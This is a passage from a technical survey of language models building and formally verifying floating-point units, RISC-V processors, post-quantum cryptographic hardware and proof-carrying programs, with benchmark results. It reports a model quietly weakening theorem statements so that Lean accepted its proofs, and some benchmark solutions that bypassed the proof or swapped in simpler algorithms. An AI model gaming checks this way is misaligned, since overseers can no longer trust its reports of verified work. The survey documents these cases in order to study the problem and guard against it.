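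The fused multiply-add was too hard for this method. It has three 32-bit inputs, so there are $2^{96}$ input combinations, but the main obstacle is multiplying two 24-bit significands. The circuit forms 576 one-bit products and adds them through layers of XOR gates, which are hard for SAT solvers. Three solving tools failed to finish. The solver could handle multiplication in bfloat16, a 16-bit format for machine learning with only 8 bits of precision.

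Zhao's proof uses two versions of the circuit to avoid reasoning about the multiplier's gates. The simple version puts the product and `c` into a 470-bit field, wide enough to hold their exact sum, then adds them and rounds once. Zhao proved in Lean that this version's result is correctly rounded, treating the multiplication as ordinary multiplication of whole numbers.

The simple version is large and slow, so Zhao designed a second version with a 98-bit field, in which a sticky bit replaces the bits that don't fit. Both versions send the same inputs to the same multiplier. The proof can therefore use a variable $P$ for the product and show that both versions give the same result after adding `c` to $P$ and rounding, without analyzing how the gates compute $P$.

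The rest of the proof relies on a fact about rounding. Take two whole numbers $m_1$ and $m_2$ that represent the unrounded results, and ignore their lowest $g$ bits. They round to the same value if

$$\lfloor m_1/2^g \rfloor = \lfloor m_2/2^g \rfloor$$

and the ignored bits are either all zero in both numbers or not all zero in both, provided $g$ is low enough that the ignored bits lie below the ones that decide a tie. For example, $1 + 2^{-11} + 2^{-21}$ and $1 + 2^{-11} + 2^{-15}$ both round up to $1 + 2^{-10}$ in the 16-bit format, because it matters only that something lies beyond the halfway point.

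Subtracting a small number from an exact power of two needed separate treatment because the leading bit disappears and the rounding position moves down by one. With that case included, the proof covers all $2^{96}$ inputs, so the fast version rounds correctly, like the slow one. It also uses 44% fewer logic cells.

| Design | Reference | Method | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTLScout, 16-bit multiplier | Bit-exact model | Simulation | All $2^{32}$ |
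| RTLScout, 32-bit adder | Trusted model | Simulation | 16 million of $2^{64}$ |
| ARCH, 32-bit adder | Formal definition of IEEE 754 | Solver | All $2^{64}$ |
| ARCH, 32-bit fused multiply-add | Exact $a \cdot b + c$, rounded once | Lean proof | All $2^{96}$ |

Zhao specifies which parts of IEEE 754 these proofs cover. The arithmetic units always round to nearest with ties to even, and a program can't select another rule. They don't produce the standard's status flags, which report events such as overflow. When a result is NaN, they return a fixed bit pattern, which each proof treats as the correct answer. Supporting the flags or the other rounding rules would require building and verifying more hardware.

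The bfloat16 fused multiply-add is not correctly rounded. It rounds to 32 bits and then again to bfloat16, as many AI chips do, so on a small fraction of inputs the result is off by one unit in the last place. Zhao found that the second rounding was not harmless, contrary to an earlier argument for the design, and changed the claim.

### Model-written properties for an adder

Language models can also write the properties that a model checker proves. In *Formal that "Floats" High*, Mohanty, Viswambharan and Gadde (2025) tested this on an open-source 32-bit adder, with and without a reference design for comparison. Agents built on each of four models wrote assertions, ran a commercial checker, and revised the assertions. In half of the trials, an engineer helped the agents correct mistakes.

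With a reference, the table gives the number of assertions the checker proved. Without one, it gives *formal coverage*, a measure of how much of the design the assertions check.

| Model | With a reference, no help | With a reference and help | No reference, no help | No reference, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 62.1% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 3 of 9 | 6 of 6 | 62.1% | 69.3% |
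| GPT-4.1 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 66.1% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5 | 14 of 15 | 3 of 3 | 90.7% | 92.3% |

When the reference was available, two handwritten assertions were enough for 98.4% coverage, and the models' assertions reached the same level. But this was an easy task. GPT-5's final three assertions check that the two designs, given the same inputs, produce results with the same sign, exponent and significand. Together they only check that the designs are equivalent, which a miter does without anybody writing assertions.

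Without the reference, a model has to determine what an adder should do internally, such as how far to shift a number and when to set the sticky bit. GPT-5 needed 21 assertions and an engineer's help to reach 92.3%. That figure doesn't show that the assertions check for the behaviour IEEE 754 requires.

The main theorem applies only to normalized inputs, which leaves out zeros, subnormals, infinities and NaNs. These occur in about 1.6% of all pairs of 32-bit inputs, but most of the standard's special rules apply to them. Mohanty and colleagues studied only this one adder, and newer models may do better.

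### Why elementary functions are hard to round

Software has to supply the functions that IEEE 754 only recommends, such as $e^x$. A sum or product has a finite number of bits, so a sticky bit can summarize whatever doesn't fit. The exact value of $e^x$ usually has infinitely many digits, and a program can compute only some of them. If those digits put the value very close to a point where the rounded result changes, the program can't determine which side the value is on.

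*Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia* (2025) uses the example of $e^{1.46875}$ in bfloat16, rounded toward zero. Bfloat16 numbers between 4 and 8 are $1/32$ apart. The exact value is about 4.343802, so the correct result is 4.34375, the closest bfloat16 number below it. An approximation that is too low by 0.0001 falls below 4.34375, and rounding it toward zero gives 4.3125.

Nobody has a general formula for how many extra digits are enough, a problem known as the *table maker's dilemma*. *The table maker's quantum search* (2026) defines the *hardness to round* of a function as the smallest precision sufficient for all inputs. For small formats, a computer can find it by trying every input. A 32-bit function of one variable has $2^{32}$ inputs, the same number as RTLScout's multiplier. This is no longer possible at 64 bits. *Worst Cases for Correct Rounding of the Elementary Functions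 in Double Precision* (Lefèvre and Muller, 2000) reports the results of a four-year search for the hardest inputs.

Correctly rounded libraries often use Ziv's method, which first computes a quick approximation with a known error bound. If every value within the bound rounds to the same number, the library returns that number. Otherwise it repeats the calculation with more precision. For 32-bit results, the RLIBM project instead finds the range of 64-bit values that round to the right answer and looks for a simple polynomial whose results always fall in that range.

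The code of correctly rounded maths libraries is long and intricate. *ZIV* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2026) reports that CORE-MATH has 161,000 lines for 193 functions, and LLVM-libc has 61,000 for 117. Most programs don't use such libraries. *Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit* (2026) notes that standard maths libraries, including the widely used GLIBC, typically don't guarantee correct rounding. This may change, since Lee and colleagues expect the next version of IEEE 754 to require correct rounding for core functions.

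A correctly rounded function would be a good test for language models because it has exactly one right answer for each ordinary input and rounding rule, but very little has been published on how well they write such code. Work on CORE-MATH, RLIBM and ZIV doesn't describe the library code as model-written. The results for RTL don't transfer easily, because a model writing a correctly rounded function would have to choose the approximation and bound its error, while FormalRTL's models had a C function to follow.

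Checking a 64-bit function would also be difficult. Lee and colleagues tested three new functions on a billion random inputs each and found every result correctly rounded. But each test covered only about one in 18 billion possible inputs, and the hard cases are rare. A convincing check would need a proof of the error bound and knowledge of the hardest inputs.

### Double rounding and a model-written proof

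*A Novel Approach to Generate Correctly Rounded Math Libraries* (2020) shows that reusing a correct 32-bit library for a smaller format, to avoid writing a new one, can give wrong results, for example when computing $10^x$ in bfloat16. The cause is *double rounding*, which also affects ARCH's bfloat16 fused multiply-add.

Saiki and colleagues illustrate double rounding with two small formats. In the target format, 1 and 1.5 are neighbours. The intermediate format also has 1.125, 1.25 and 1.375 between them. Rounding 1.26 directly to the target gives 1.5, the nearer neighbour. Rounding it to the intermediate format first gives 1.25, which is exactly halfway between 1 and 1.5, and that tie rounds to 1.

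The remedy is to *round to odd* in the first step. If the exact value doesn't fit, the program picks the neighbour whose last bit is 1. For 1.26, the neighbours are 1.25 (1.010 in binary) and 1.375 (1.011). Rounding to odd gives 1.375, which then rounds correctly to 1.5. The odd last bit acts as a sticky bit, recording that the value was inexact.

Saiki and colleagues worked out when double rounding is safe in general. Of 16 combinations of rounding rules, they found six that always work if the intermediate format is large enough, and these need at most two extra bits of precision. Rounding to nearest twice is not among the six and can fail however wide the intermediate format is.

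Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 wrote the Lean proofs of these results. *Autoformalizing Double Rounding*, a blog post from the University of Washington's PLSE research group, describes the first attempt, which used Opus 4.7. The post's writer, who also co-wrote the paper, already had proofs on paper and asked the model to translate the definitions, theorems and proofs into Lean. In less than an hour, the model had proved the theorems about when one format contains another and a couple of the six theorems about double rounding.

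The author then noticed that the model had added conditions to some of the theorems, making them weaker than the ones in the paper. Lean had still accepted the proofs because it checks them only against the theorems as written.

When asked to remove the conditions, the model eventually produced a counterexample showing that the paper's definition of rounding to odd was incomplete. In a format with 1 bit of precision, every nonzero number is a power of two with significand 1, so both neighbours can have odd significands and the rule doesn't choose between them. The author corrected the definition and excluded one format. A second counterexample showed that one more condition was necessary, although a weaker one than the model had added.

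The last theorem took much longer. After nearly two working days of prompting, the model had proved all eight theorems in more than 5,000 lines of Lean. The author mostly told it to keep going, but also had to notice the added conditions and decide how to repair the definition.

For the current version of the paper, the team wrote the definitions and theorem statements in Lean by hand and left only the proofs to the models. A model could still fail to finish a proof or write an ugly one, but it could no longer make a theorem easier to prove by changing the statement.

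## Processors and cryptographic hardware built from published standards

While IEEE 754 defines the results of single operations, other published standards define whole processors or encryption schemes, and engineers have used language models to build hardware from both kinds. These standards specify what the hardware must output, but mostly leave open its internal design and how long it takes.

### What an instruction set defines

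An *instruction-set architecture* is the interface between a processor and the programs that run on it. It defines how each instruction changes memory, the registers (a few dozen numbered storage cells inside the processor) and the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. Nearly all the processor research below uses RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may implement.

On a 32-bit RISC-V processor, the instruction `add x3, x1, x2` adds registers `x1` and `x2`, stores the low 32 bits of the sum in `x3`, advances the program counter by 4 bytes, and changes nothing else.

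The designer decides how the processor does this. Most processors have a *pipeline*, which splits the work into stages so that several instructions are in progress at once. An *out-of-order* processor also starts later instructions while earlier ones wait for data, and *caches* keep copies of recently used memory nearby. These techniques make programs faster but must not change their results, which is hard to get right. For example, if the instruction just before the `add` writes 5 to `x1`, the new value may still be in the pipeline when the `add` needs it. The designer has to add wires that forward the new value, or the processor will add the old one.

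### Checking one instruction

The RISC-V manual is in English, so a tool needs a version that it can execute. One such version is written in Sail, which YosysHQ describes as a language for instruction semantics. Simplified, its rule for `add` is a single assignment, where `rs1` and `rs2` are the source registers and `rd` is the destination:

```
X(rd) = X(rs1) + X(rs2)
```

Tools can turn a Sail definition into a simulator or into definitions for a proof assistant, but several of the projects below tested against Spike, an older RISC-V simulator written by hand. The engineer runs the same program on Spike and on the simulated circuit, then compares what each instruction wrote. If `x1` held 0 before it received the 5, Spike gives 12 for the `add`, and the processor without forwarding gives 7.

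In *CPU-Eval* (Iwata, Masuda and Ishihara, 2026), the model Gemma 4 31B wrote the arithmetic unit of Ibex, a small open-source processor, but dropped the top bit of the numbers that the divider works on. As a result, a division in one test program gave −6 instead of −7, and the comparison with Spike identified the exact instruction.

This method checks only the programs that someone runs. The *riscv-formal* framework instead uses a solver to search for any sequence of instructions that breaks an assertion about the processor's behavior. The processor must output the extra signals defined by YosysHQ's *RISC-V Formal Interface (RVFI)*. For every completed instruction, these signals give the values it read, the value it wrote, and the program counter before and after. For `add`, the assertion is that the value written equals the sum of the values read and that the program counter has moved by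 4.

The processor without forwarding can pass this check. It reports reading 0 and 7 and writing 7, which is a correct sum. A separate check catches the fault by requiring each value read from a register to equal the last value written there.

According to *riscv-formal Verification Procedure*, the framework's script generates bounded model checks, which cover every program but only for a limited number of cycles. A project may also check only part of the instruction set. For example, croyde-riscv's *riscv-formal Flow* covers instructions available to ordinary programs but not the privileged operations that an operating system uses. The framework has its own formal description of RISC-V, separate from the Sail one, and includes scripts that compare this description with Spike.

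### Processors that agents built or reworked

*Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (Mohammed, 2025) used an agent to build two simple processors. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) had an agent go from a short brief to a finished chip layout. *From Seed to BLOOM* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) and *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) started from working processors and had agents make them faster. All four projects tested their processors, but none proved them correct.

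| Processor | Models | Human role | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammed's two processors | Models including Gemini Pro and GPT-5 mini | Approved each fix and corrected some code | Simulation against a Python model of the instruction set |
| Design Conductor's VerCore | Unnamed frontier models | Wrote a 219-word brief and ended the run | Simulation against Spike |
| BLOOM | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | Designed the agent system, changed its goal midway, helped with a few bugs | Benchmark programs totalling 30 trillion instructions |
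| Itoh and Kadomoto's core | GPT models, Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Set goals, suggested directions, approved work | Simulation against a Python model, then runs on real hardware |

Mohammed's agent wrote and tested each module separately, and the worst errors appeared when it combined them. In some designs, the decoder and the execution unit used different binary codes for the same instruction. An engineer solved this by putting all the codes in one shared file.

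In 12 hours, Design Conductor produced several versions of VerCore, a 32-bit processor with a five-stage pipeline. The best has an estimated clock speed of 1.48 GHz. The agent wrote a testbench around Spike and used it to find bugs, including one where the processor executed an instruction that a jump should have skipped. The brief limited the processor to 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. Without that limit, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor, which would still have satisfied the instruction set.

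The paper's title describes VerCore as "Linux-capable", but the paper reports tests with programs such as MD5 and the small benchmark CoreMark, and no Linux boot. The brief omits the atomic instructions and memory management that standard Linux systems on RISC-V rely on. An earlier machine-designed RISC-V processor did run Linux, according to *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023). The method used to design that processor learned the circuit from examples of inputs and outputs, without a language model.

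In *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), the VerCore team reports that others in the industry have commented that open-source RISC-V processors may have been in the models' training data, which would have made the task easier.

BLOOM is a reworked version of BOOM, an out-of-order processor that researchers had developed for more than a decade. In less than a month, agents proposed, wrote and tested dozens of changes. BLOOM runs a standard set of benchmarks 2.34 times as fast as BOOM, because it completes 85% more instructions per cycle and its estimated clock speed is 27% higher.

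The estimate is for an older 130-nanometre manufacturing process whose details are public. In a commercial 16-nanometre process, BLOOM's slowest chain of logic, which limits the clock speed, is about 14% longer than BOOM's. The overall gain there would be about 1.6 times instead of 2.34. The agents could not optimize for the commercial process because its details are confidential. Earlier in the project, when asked only to raise instructions per cycle, they made the slowest chain 2.5 times as long, which cancelled the gain.

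During the search, each candidate ran short tests and 128 benchmark excerpts, totaling fewer than 4 billion instructions. The full benchmarks, which cover only ten programs, later ran 30 trillion instructions and exposed a few complex bugs that the agents needed human guidance to fix. Some of the changes also reduce the waiting around *fences*, instructions that control the order in which other cores see a core's memory accesses. Ordinary benchmarks are weak evidence that such changes are correct, because ordering errors show up mainly when several cores share data.

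Itoh and Kadomoto's agents turned a very simple processor into an out-of-order one that completes up to three instructions per cycle. They tested it on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable logic. On the CoreMark benchmark, it scored 12% higher per megahertz than the best published result the team cites for an open-source 32-bit core of this kind.

One rejected version used fewer cycles over 10 CoreMark iterations but 10% more over 8,000. At iteration 238, it entered a slow state and stayed there. A predictor had learned to delay certain memory reads, and the delays prevented the events that would have corrected the prediction. A comparison with the instruction set can't detect this kind of fault, because every instruction still gives the right result.

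### How often models succeed

Case reports like these show that a team built a processor that passed certain tests, but not how often the method works, because teams tend to write up the projects that succeeded, often after a lot of preparation. Cui and colleagues, for example, spent many months developing their agent system before the final run. Measuring a success rate takes many attempts under the same conditions.

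Iwata and colleagues built CPU-Eval from 339 modules of six open-source RISC-V processors, including BOOM and Ibex. A model writes one module from a description, and the benchmark puts it back into the processor and runs programs. The module can therefore differ internally from the original if the differences don't affect the programs, whereas RealBench's formal check compares each processor module directly with the original.

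Claude Opus 5 passed 62.9% of the time with one try, compared with 92.7% on VerilogEval v2. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47.5% of the time. Claude's rate fell to 43.5% on SystemVerilog modules of more than 500 lines. Both models ran at low reasoning effort and without feedback from tests, so an agent would probably do better.

The team also planted faults in each module to test its checks. One faulty module wrote zero to memory on every store but passed at first because the comparison covered instructions and registers but not memory. The team then added memory writes to the comparison.

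In *LACE*, Zheng, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured how often GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could add new instructions to existing processors. They gave it an agent system with expert-designed templates and had it try to add each of five instructions to each of four small processors nine times. In 72.8% of the 180 runs, the result compiled and passed riscv-formal's checks for both the original instructions and the new one. GPT-4o succeeded every time with the simplest instruction, a bit rotation, and half the time with the hardest, which computes sines and cosines. Without the agent system, it managed only the rotation, in at most two of nine attempts.

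These five instructions are not in the RISC-V standard, so somebody had to write the properties that define them, and the paper doesn't identify who did. If GPT-4o wrote both the properties and the circuit, the same misunderstanding could appear in both and pass the check. The evidence for the original instructions is stronger because their properties came with riscv-formal.

### A proof for an out-of-order multiprocessor

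When several cores share memory, the instruction set allows more than one result. Suppose the memory locations `x` and `y` both start at 0 and two cores run these instructions:

| Core 1 | Core 2 |
|---|---|
| Store 1 in `x` | Load `y` into `a0` |
| Store 1 in `y` | Load `x` into `a1` |

If every core worked strictly in order, `a0` = 1 would imply `a1` = 1. RISC-V allows `a0` = 1 with `a1` = 0 because the second core may perform its loads in the opposite order. But if both loads read the same location, the second load must not return an older value than the first.

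A proof therefore has to show that the instruction set allows every result the hardware can give, a relationship called *refinement*. It can't show that the hardware always gives the same result as the reference. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor* (Lee and Kang, 2026) proves refinement in the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq. The theorem covers any number of cores, any buffer sizes, and programs of any length.

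The reference is a published model of RISC-V in which each core executes one instruction at a time, in program order. A core may *promise* a write before it reaches the store instruction, as long as it could go on to perform that write while running alone. Promises allow a later store to become visible before an earlier one, even though each core executes in order.

The proof has two main parts:

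1. **From the real core to an in-order core.** The real core may compute a result early, but it makes results final in program order. The in-order core waits and executes each instruction only when the real core finalizes it. The proof shows that the values used in the early computation are still the right ones at that point. If a load has read a value that is too old, the hardware must discard it and try again.
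2. **From many in-order cores to RISC-V.** In the hardware, a store executes first and reaches memory later. In the RISC-V model, a promised write appears in memory first and the store instruction follows. The proof therefore lets the RISC-V model fall behind, records the steps it still has to make, and shows that it can always catch up.

To simplify the first part, Lee and Kang placed another specification between the real core and the in-order specification. The added specification still executes instructions out of order, but it keeps all unfinished ones in one list instead of several buffers.

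Claude and Codex agents wrote most of the proof scripts. The larger models, Fable and Astra, planned and coordinated, while Sonnet and Luna wrote the scripts. Lee and Kang designed the initial specifications, the hardware and the initial invariants, and had to approve any change to the hardware or the specifications. The agents could freely change invariants and intermediate lemmas, since doing so doesn't alter the final theorem.

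An agent found an error in Lee and Kang's intermediate specification, not in RISC-V. To reduce the number of cases, they had left out the state of a load that is ready to go to memory but has not yet been sent. The agent produced examples in which this specification allowed results that the in-order core did not, and correctly proposed restoring the missing state. The error could not have led to a false final theorem, because the intermediate specification doesn't appear in that theorem; the proof would have failed at the step that used it.

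A mistake in the RISC-V model itself is potentially more serious, and an agent made one when asked to add atomic instructions, which read and write a location in one indivisible step. It made each atomic write visible only after all the core's earlier stores, but the hardware can make some atomic writes visible sooner. Lee and Kang suggested allowing the core to promise such a write in advance, as the model already did for a similar instruction. The proof could not have succeeded with the agent's rule, which was too strict. A rule that was too permissive could have gone unnoticed because it would have made the theorem easier to prove, which is a good reason for people to review such definitions. When an agent added a program counter and an instruction decoder to the model, Lee and Kang compared about 500 lines with the original by hand.

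The theorem treats memory as an abstract component, so it doesn't cover caches. It also doesn't guarantee progress, so a core that stopped forever would satisfy it. The design is simpler than BLOOM and lacks register renaming, a standard way to let more instructions run at once.

A translator produces two versions of the design from the same source, one for Rocq and one for making circuits. The proof covers the Rocq version, so the circuit's correctness also depends on the translator. Lee and Kang ran the circuit version on the official RISC-V tests for the instructions it supports, and it passed. They also ran small two-core programs and saw the reorderings they expected.

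### Post-quantum hardware from FIPS standards

Cryptographic standards are unusually precise references. In 2024, the US standards institute NIST published two standards for schemes meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. FIPS 203 defines ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key, and FIPS 204 defines ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. The standards give pseudocode, and NIST supplies test cases, so engineers can compare a device's output with the expected output byte for byte.

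In *From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) had Claude agents adapt an existing design for both schemes to a new FPGA card with three times the clock speed. The port changed or added 12,875 lines of RTL. One experienced engineer answered the agents' questions and did all the work on the physical card, spending at least 19 hours over 15 weeks, according to the logs.

The method has seven stages:

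1. Agents prepare a software reference for each scheme and check it against published test cases.
2. They write the hardware and the software that controls it.
3. They rewrite slow parts until the design meets its clock speed.
4. They write a test for each claim about the design. The test must pass on the real code and fail on a deliberately wrong input and on versions with planted faults.
5. Other agents review the work, each from one viewpoint such as security, and further agents try to disprove what they find.
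6. The design moves from simulation to published test cases, then to the card, and finally to a long run.
7. The agents log the time, the number of attempts and the result.

The finished device's interface can handle 85 of NIST's 285 test cases, and the device passed all 85. It also passed 484 further signature tests whose answers two independent programs agreed on. An early version had a table of constants mistakenly filled with zeros, but every build still met its timing target. The fault went unnoticed for about three and a half weeks, until the design first ran on the card and two of six operations gave wrong results.

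The known-answer tests did not detect four security flaws from the original design. Two were in the signature verifier, which skipped two checks that ML-DSA requires. A verifier must reject a signature if one part of it, the *hint*, is badly formed, or if numbers in another part, $z$, are too large. Of the 484 tests, 242 check invalid signatures, but these all use an altered message or the wrong key rather than a malformed signature.

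Either of the other two flaws allowed a malicious host computer to recover an encrypted secret key, although every output in the tests was correct. The device encrypts keys before storing them outside the chip, using a *nonce*, a value that must not repeat. The old design let the host choose the nonce. It also let the encryption unit and the random number generator use the same hashing circuit at once.

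Agents found all four flaws during the project, but only after 7 to 13 weeks. To measure how reliable such reviews are, the team later gave fresh copies of Claude Opus 5.5 the old design with a plain request to review it:

| Flaw | Found when told which part to review | Found when given the whole design |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier doesn't check the hint's format | 9 of 9 | 3 of 6 |
| Verifier doesn't limit $z$ | 9 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
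| Two units can share the hashing circuit | 9 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| Host chooses the nonce | 9 of 9 | 6 of 6 |

Naming the part helped a lot in finding the verifier flaws. But the first column probably overstates how well reviews work in general, because the team chose parts it knew were flawed and the same model had found these flaws before.

The results were less favourable with new flaws. A program made random one-line changes to security code in the new design, and the team told the reviewers which part to look at. The reviewers found the flaws planted in the verifier in all 20 sessions, but found those planted in the key-protection code in only 3 of 20. They raised false alarms in 3 of 24 sessions on clean code.

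Formal checks detected every planted flaw in the key-protection code because the team kept a flaw there only if a formal check failed on it. The team also added one of the checks for the experiment. The result shows that formal tools can catch flaws that reviewers miss, but not what share of real flaws they would catch.

The team also measured how many faults its ordinary tests missed. In stage 4, agents plant the faults themselves and improve each test until it catches all of them, so the tests always get a perfect score. For an independent measure, the team used Yosys to make 399 random one-bit changes to three modules. The tests caught 303, or 76%. Some of the other 96 changes had no effect on the module's behaviour, and for some the team could not determine whether they did. Excluding harmless changes, the detection rate was between 80% and 93%, depending on how many of the undecided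 changes were harmless.

The undetected faults showed that none of the measured tests for the decryption module checked ML-KEM's response to a bad ciphertext, which must be a random-looking key instead of an error. An agent wrote new tests from the standard, and the share of faults caught in that module rose from 48% to 74% on a new random set of faults. The original design also passed the new tests, so the gap had not hidden a bug.

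The team used a model checker to test the shared hashing circuit. In the old design, it found that both units could hold the circuit at the same time in the third cycle after reset. It proved that this can never happen in the new design, whatever the host does. The proof doesn't establish that no secrets leak, because it doesn't cover data left in the circuit when one unit hands it to the other, and the team did not study timing leaks.

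## Programs that must come with a proof

In the studies below, researchers fix a program's contract in advance. A language model must then write a proof that the verifier accepts, and usually the code as well.

### A binary search and its proof

Binary search looks for a key in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the range where the key could be. Here it is in Dafny:

```
method Search(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (r: int)
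  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]
  ensures r >= 0 ==> r < a.Length && a[r] == key
  ensures r < 0 ==> forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] != key
{
  var lo, hi := 0, a.Length;
  while lo < hi
    invariant 0 <= lo <= hi <= a.Length
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < lo || hi <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] != key
  {
    var mid := (lo + hi) / 2;
    if a[mid] < key { lo := mid + 1; }
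    else if a[mid] > key { hi := mid; }
    else { return mid; }
  }
  return -1;
}
```

The `requires` line and the two `ensures` lines are the contract. The array must be sorted, a non-negative result must be a position that holds the key, and a negative result must mean the key is absent. The `invariant` lines are part of the proof. They require that the range stays inside the array and that the key is not in the parts the search has discarded. When the loop stops, `lo` equals `hi`, so the discarded parts cover the whole array and the key is absent.

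The midpoint line is correct in Dafny because the type `int` has no upper limit. Low-level code often uses 32-bit unsigned integers, which stop at 4,294,967,295 and can wrap round to 0 beyond that. If `lo` is 2,000,000,000 and `hi` is 3,000,000,000, their sum wraps round to 705,032,704, and the midpoint comes out as 352,516,352 instead of 2,500,000,000. Halving a 32-bit sum always gives a midpoint below 2,147,483,648, so if the key is only at position 2,500,000,000, the search never reaches it and the loop never ends.

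Verus checks Rust code, which uses fixed-width integers, so it rejects the midpoint line unless the author proves that the sum fits. For large arrays the sum doesn't fit, so the author has to write `lo + (hi - lo) / 2` instead and use `lo <= hi` to prove that it can't overflow. A model that writes the same algorithm in both languages therefore has more to prove in Verus. The Dafny proof is valid, but it wouldn't cover a line-by-line translation into 32-bit code.

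### The vericoding benchmark

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) coined the term *vericoding* for writing verified code from a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean from programming exercises, library documentation and older verification benchmarks. Language models translated many of them from one language to another.

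The team tested nine models. For each task, the model was given a contract with gaps for the code and the proof. If the verifier rejected its answer, the model received the error messages and tried again, up to a total of five attempts (ten on a set of 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers).

| Language | Tasks | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
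| Verus | 2,166 | 44.2% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 2,361 | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

These totals leave out 4,006 Lean tasks that the team scored separately because their specifications were weaker.

Dafny has the highest success rate in every group of tasks, but Verus doesn't always beat Lean. On the large-number tasks, the models together solved 48.4% in Dafny, 12.9% in Lean and 4.8% in Verus. One set of 603 tasks that rely on a new Lean feature also lowers Lean's overall rate, because the models solved 7.6% of them. Without that set and its Verus counterpart, the rates would be about 33% for Lean and 40% for Verus.

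### AlgoVeri: the same contracts in three languages

A language could also score lower because its tasks are harder. *ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes this difference by using contracts that experts wrote to have the same meaning in all three languages. Many of its 77 textbook algorithms need a proof about a whole data structure. For example, the proof for inserting an item into a red-black tree must show that the entire tree stays balanced.

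The verifier checks each solution, and a language model then judges whether the code implements the requested algorithm. The table gives the share of solutions that passed the verifier, then the share that passed both checks.

| Model | Repair rounds | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 8 | 49.4% → 42.9% | 14.3% → 11.7% | 23.4% → 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 55.8% → 40.3% | 26.0% → 24.7% | 9.1% → 7.8% |

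Dafny keeps a large lead even with matching contracts, while the order of Verus and Lean depends on the model.

Some of the solutions the judge rejected had bypassed the proof. Others were correct programs that used a simpler algorithm than the task asked for, such as a union-find structure (a record of which items belong to the same group) without the shortcut that makes it fast. The contract allows this because it specifies only the result.

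### AxDafny and DafnyBench

DafnyBench tests only proof writing. It has 782 programs with their contracts and code, and the model must restore the missing invariants and assertions. The best score was 68% in 2024, and Bursuc and colleagues measured 89% for Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reached 92.7%, or 725 programs, with an agent that uses Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent reads Dafny's error messages, keeps notes on its failed attempts and has up to 20 tries. With one try and no agent, the same model scored 68.5%.

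Breen and colleagues also translated 250 programming-competition problems into Dafny contracts and had the agent write both the code and the proof. It solved 75% of the easy problems, 52% of the medium ones and 28% of the hard ones, and 56.4% overall. GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% in a single try.

An agent that chooses its own code can choose a slow algorithm that is easy to prove correct. The team converted the 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems into Python and ran the competition's tests on them. Only 38 passed, while 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory. None failed with a wrong answer. Part of the slowness comes from the way Dafny converts its data structures to Python.

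### Scores of the newest models

Much of the low Lean score in 2025 came from how the benchmark ran the models. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) reran 423 of the Lean vericoding tasks. In the original set-up, with five attempts and no extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, hardly more than GPT-5 had. Yao then let the model reason before answering, see its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematics library. With these changes, it solved 60.3% with ten model calls per task and 95.0% with 50.

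*VeriContest* (2026) is a benchmark of about 1,000 competition problems in Rust with Verus contracts. In May 2026, the best model wrote correct code from a plain-language description 97.5% of the time. Given the contract and the code, it produced a valid Verus proof only 13.8% of the time.

By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had proofs for every problem (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). They translated the contracts and Rust code for the 1,007 problems into 1,325 Lean theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The model could test drafts in Lean any number of times, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 13.8% figure, which came from a test that allowed only one answer.

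The translation preserves the midpoint problem. In the Lean version, any arithmetic operation that overflows returns a failure, and each theorem requires the program to finish without failing. The theorems apply to the original Rust only if the translation is faithful, so the team ran 105 translated programs on 19,555 test cases and found no differences. The team also used test suites to confirm 658 of the translated contracts. An agent compared 209 of the others with the originals and found none that were wrong or weaker.

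Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each proved all ten theorems in a sample at every level of reasoning effort. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, proved all ten only at medium effort or higher, and its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, proved none of the theorems it tried.

Whole software projects are still difficult for AI agents. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) adapted 43 code repositories to Lean, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. The best agent completed 27 of the repositories and proved nothing in the hardest ones. Agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building reusable lemmas. They also rewrote functions in ways that broke proofs elsewhere in the project.

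### Explanations for the gap between languages

Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Verus is harder because the author must handle machine-level details such as overflow. The binary search shows that Verus does require this extra work, but the work explains only part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues classified Gemini 3 Flash's errors and found that in Verus the model was still making many syntax and type errors after 15 rounds of repair. In Dafny it fixed most of these within a few rounds and could then work on the logic. Many Verus attempts therefore failed before the verifier checked for overflow.

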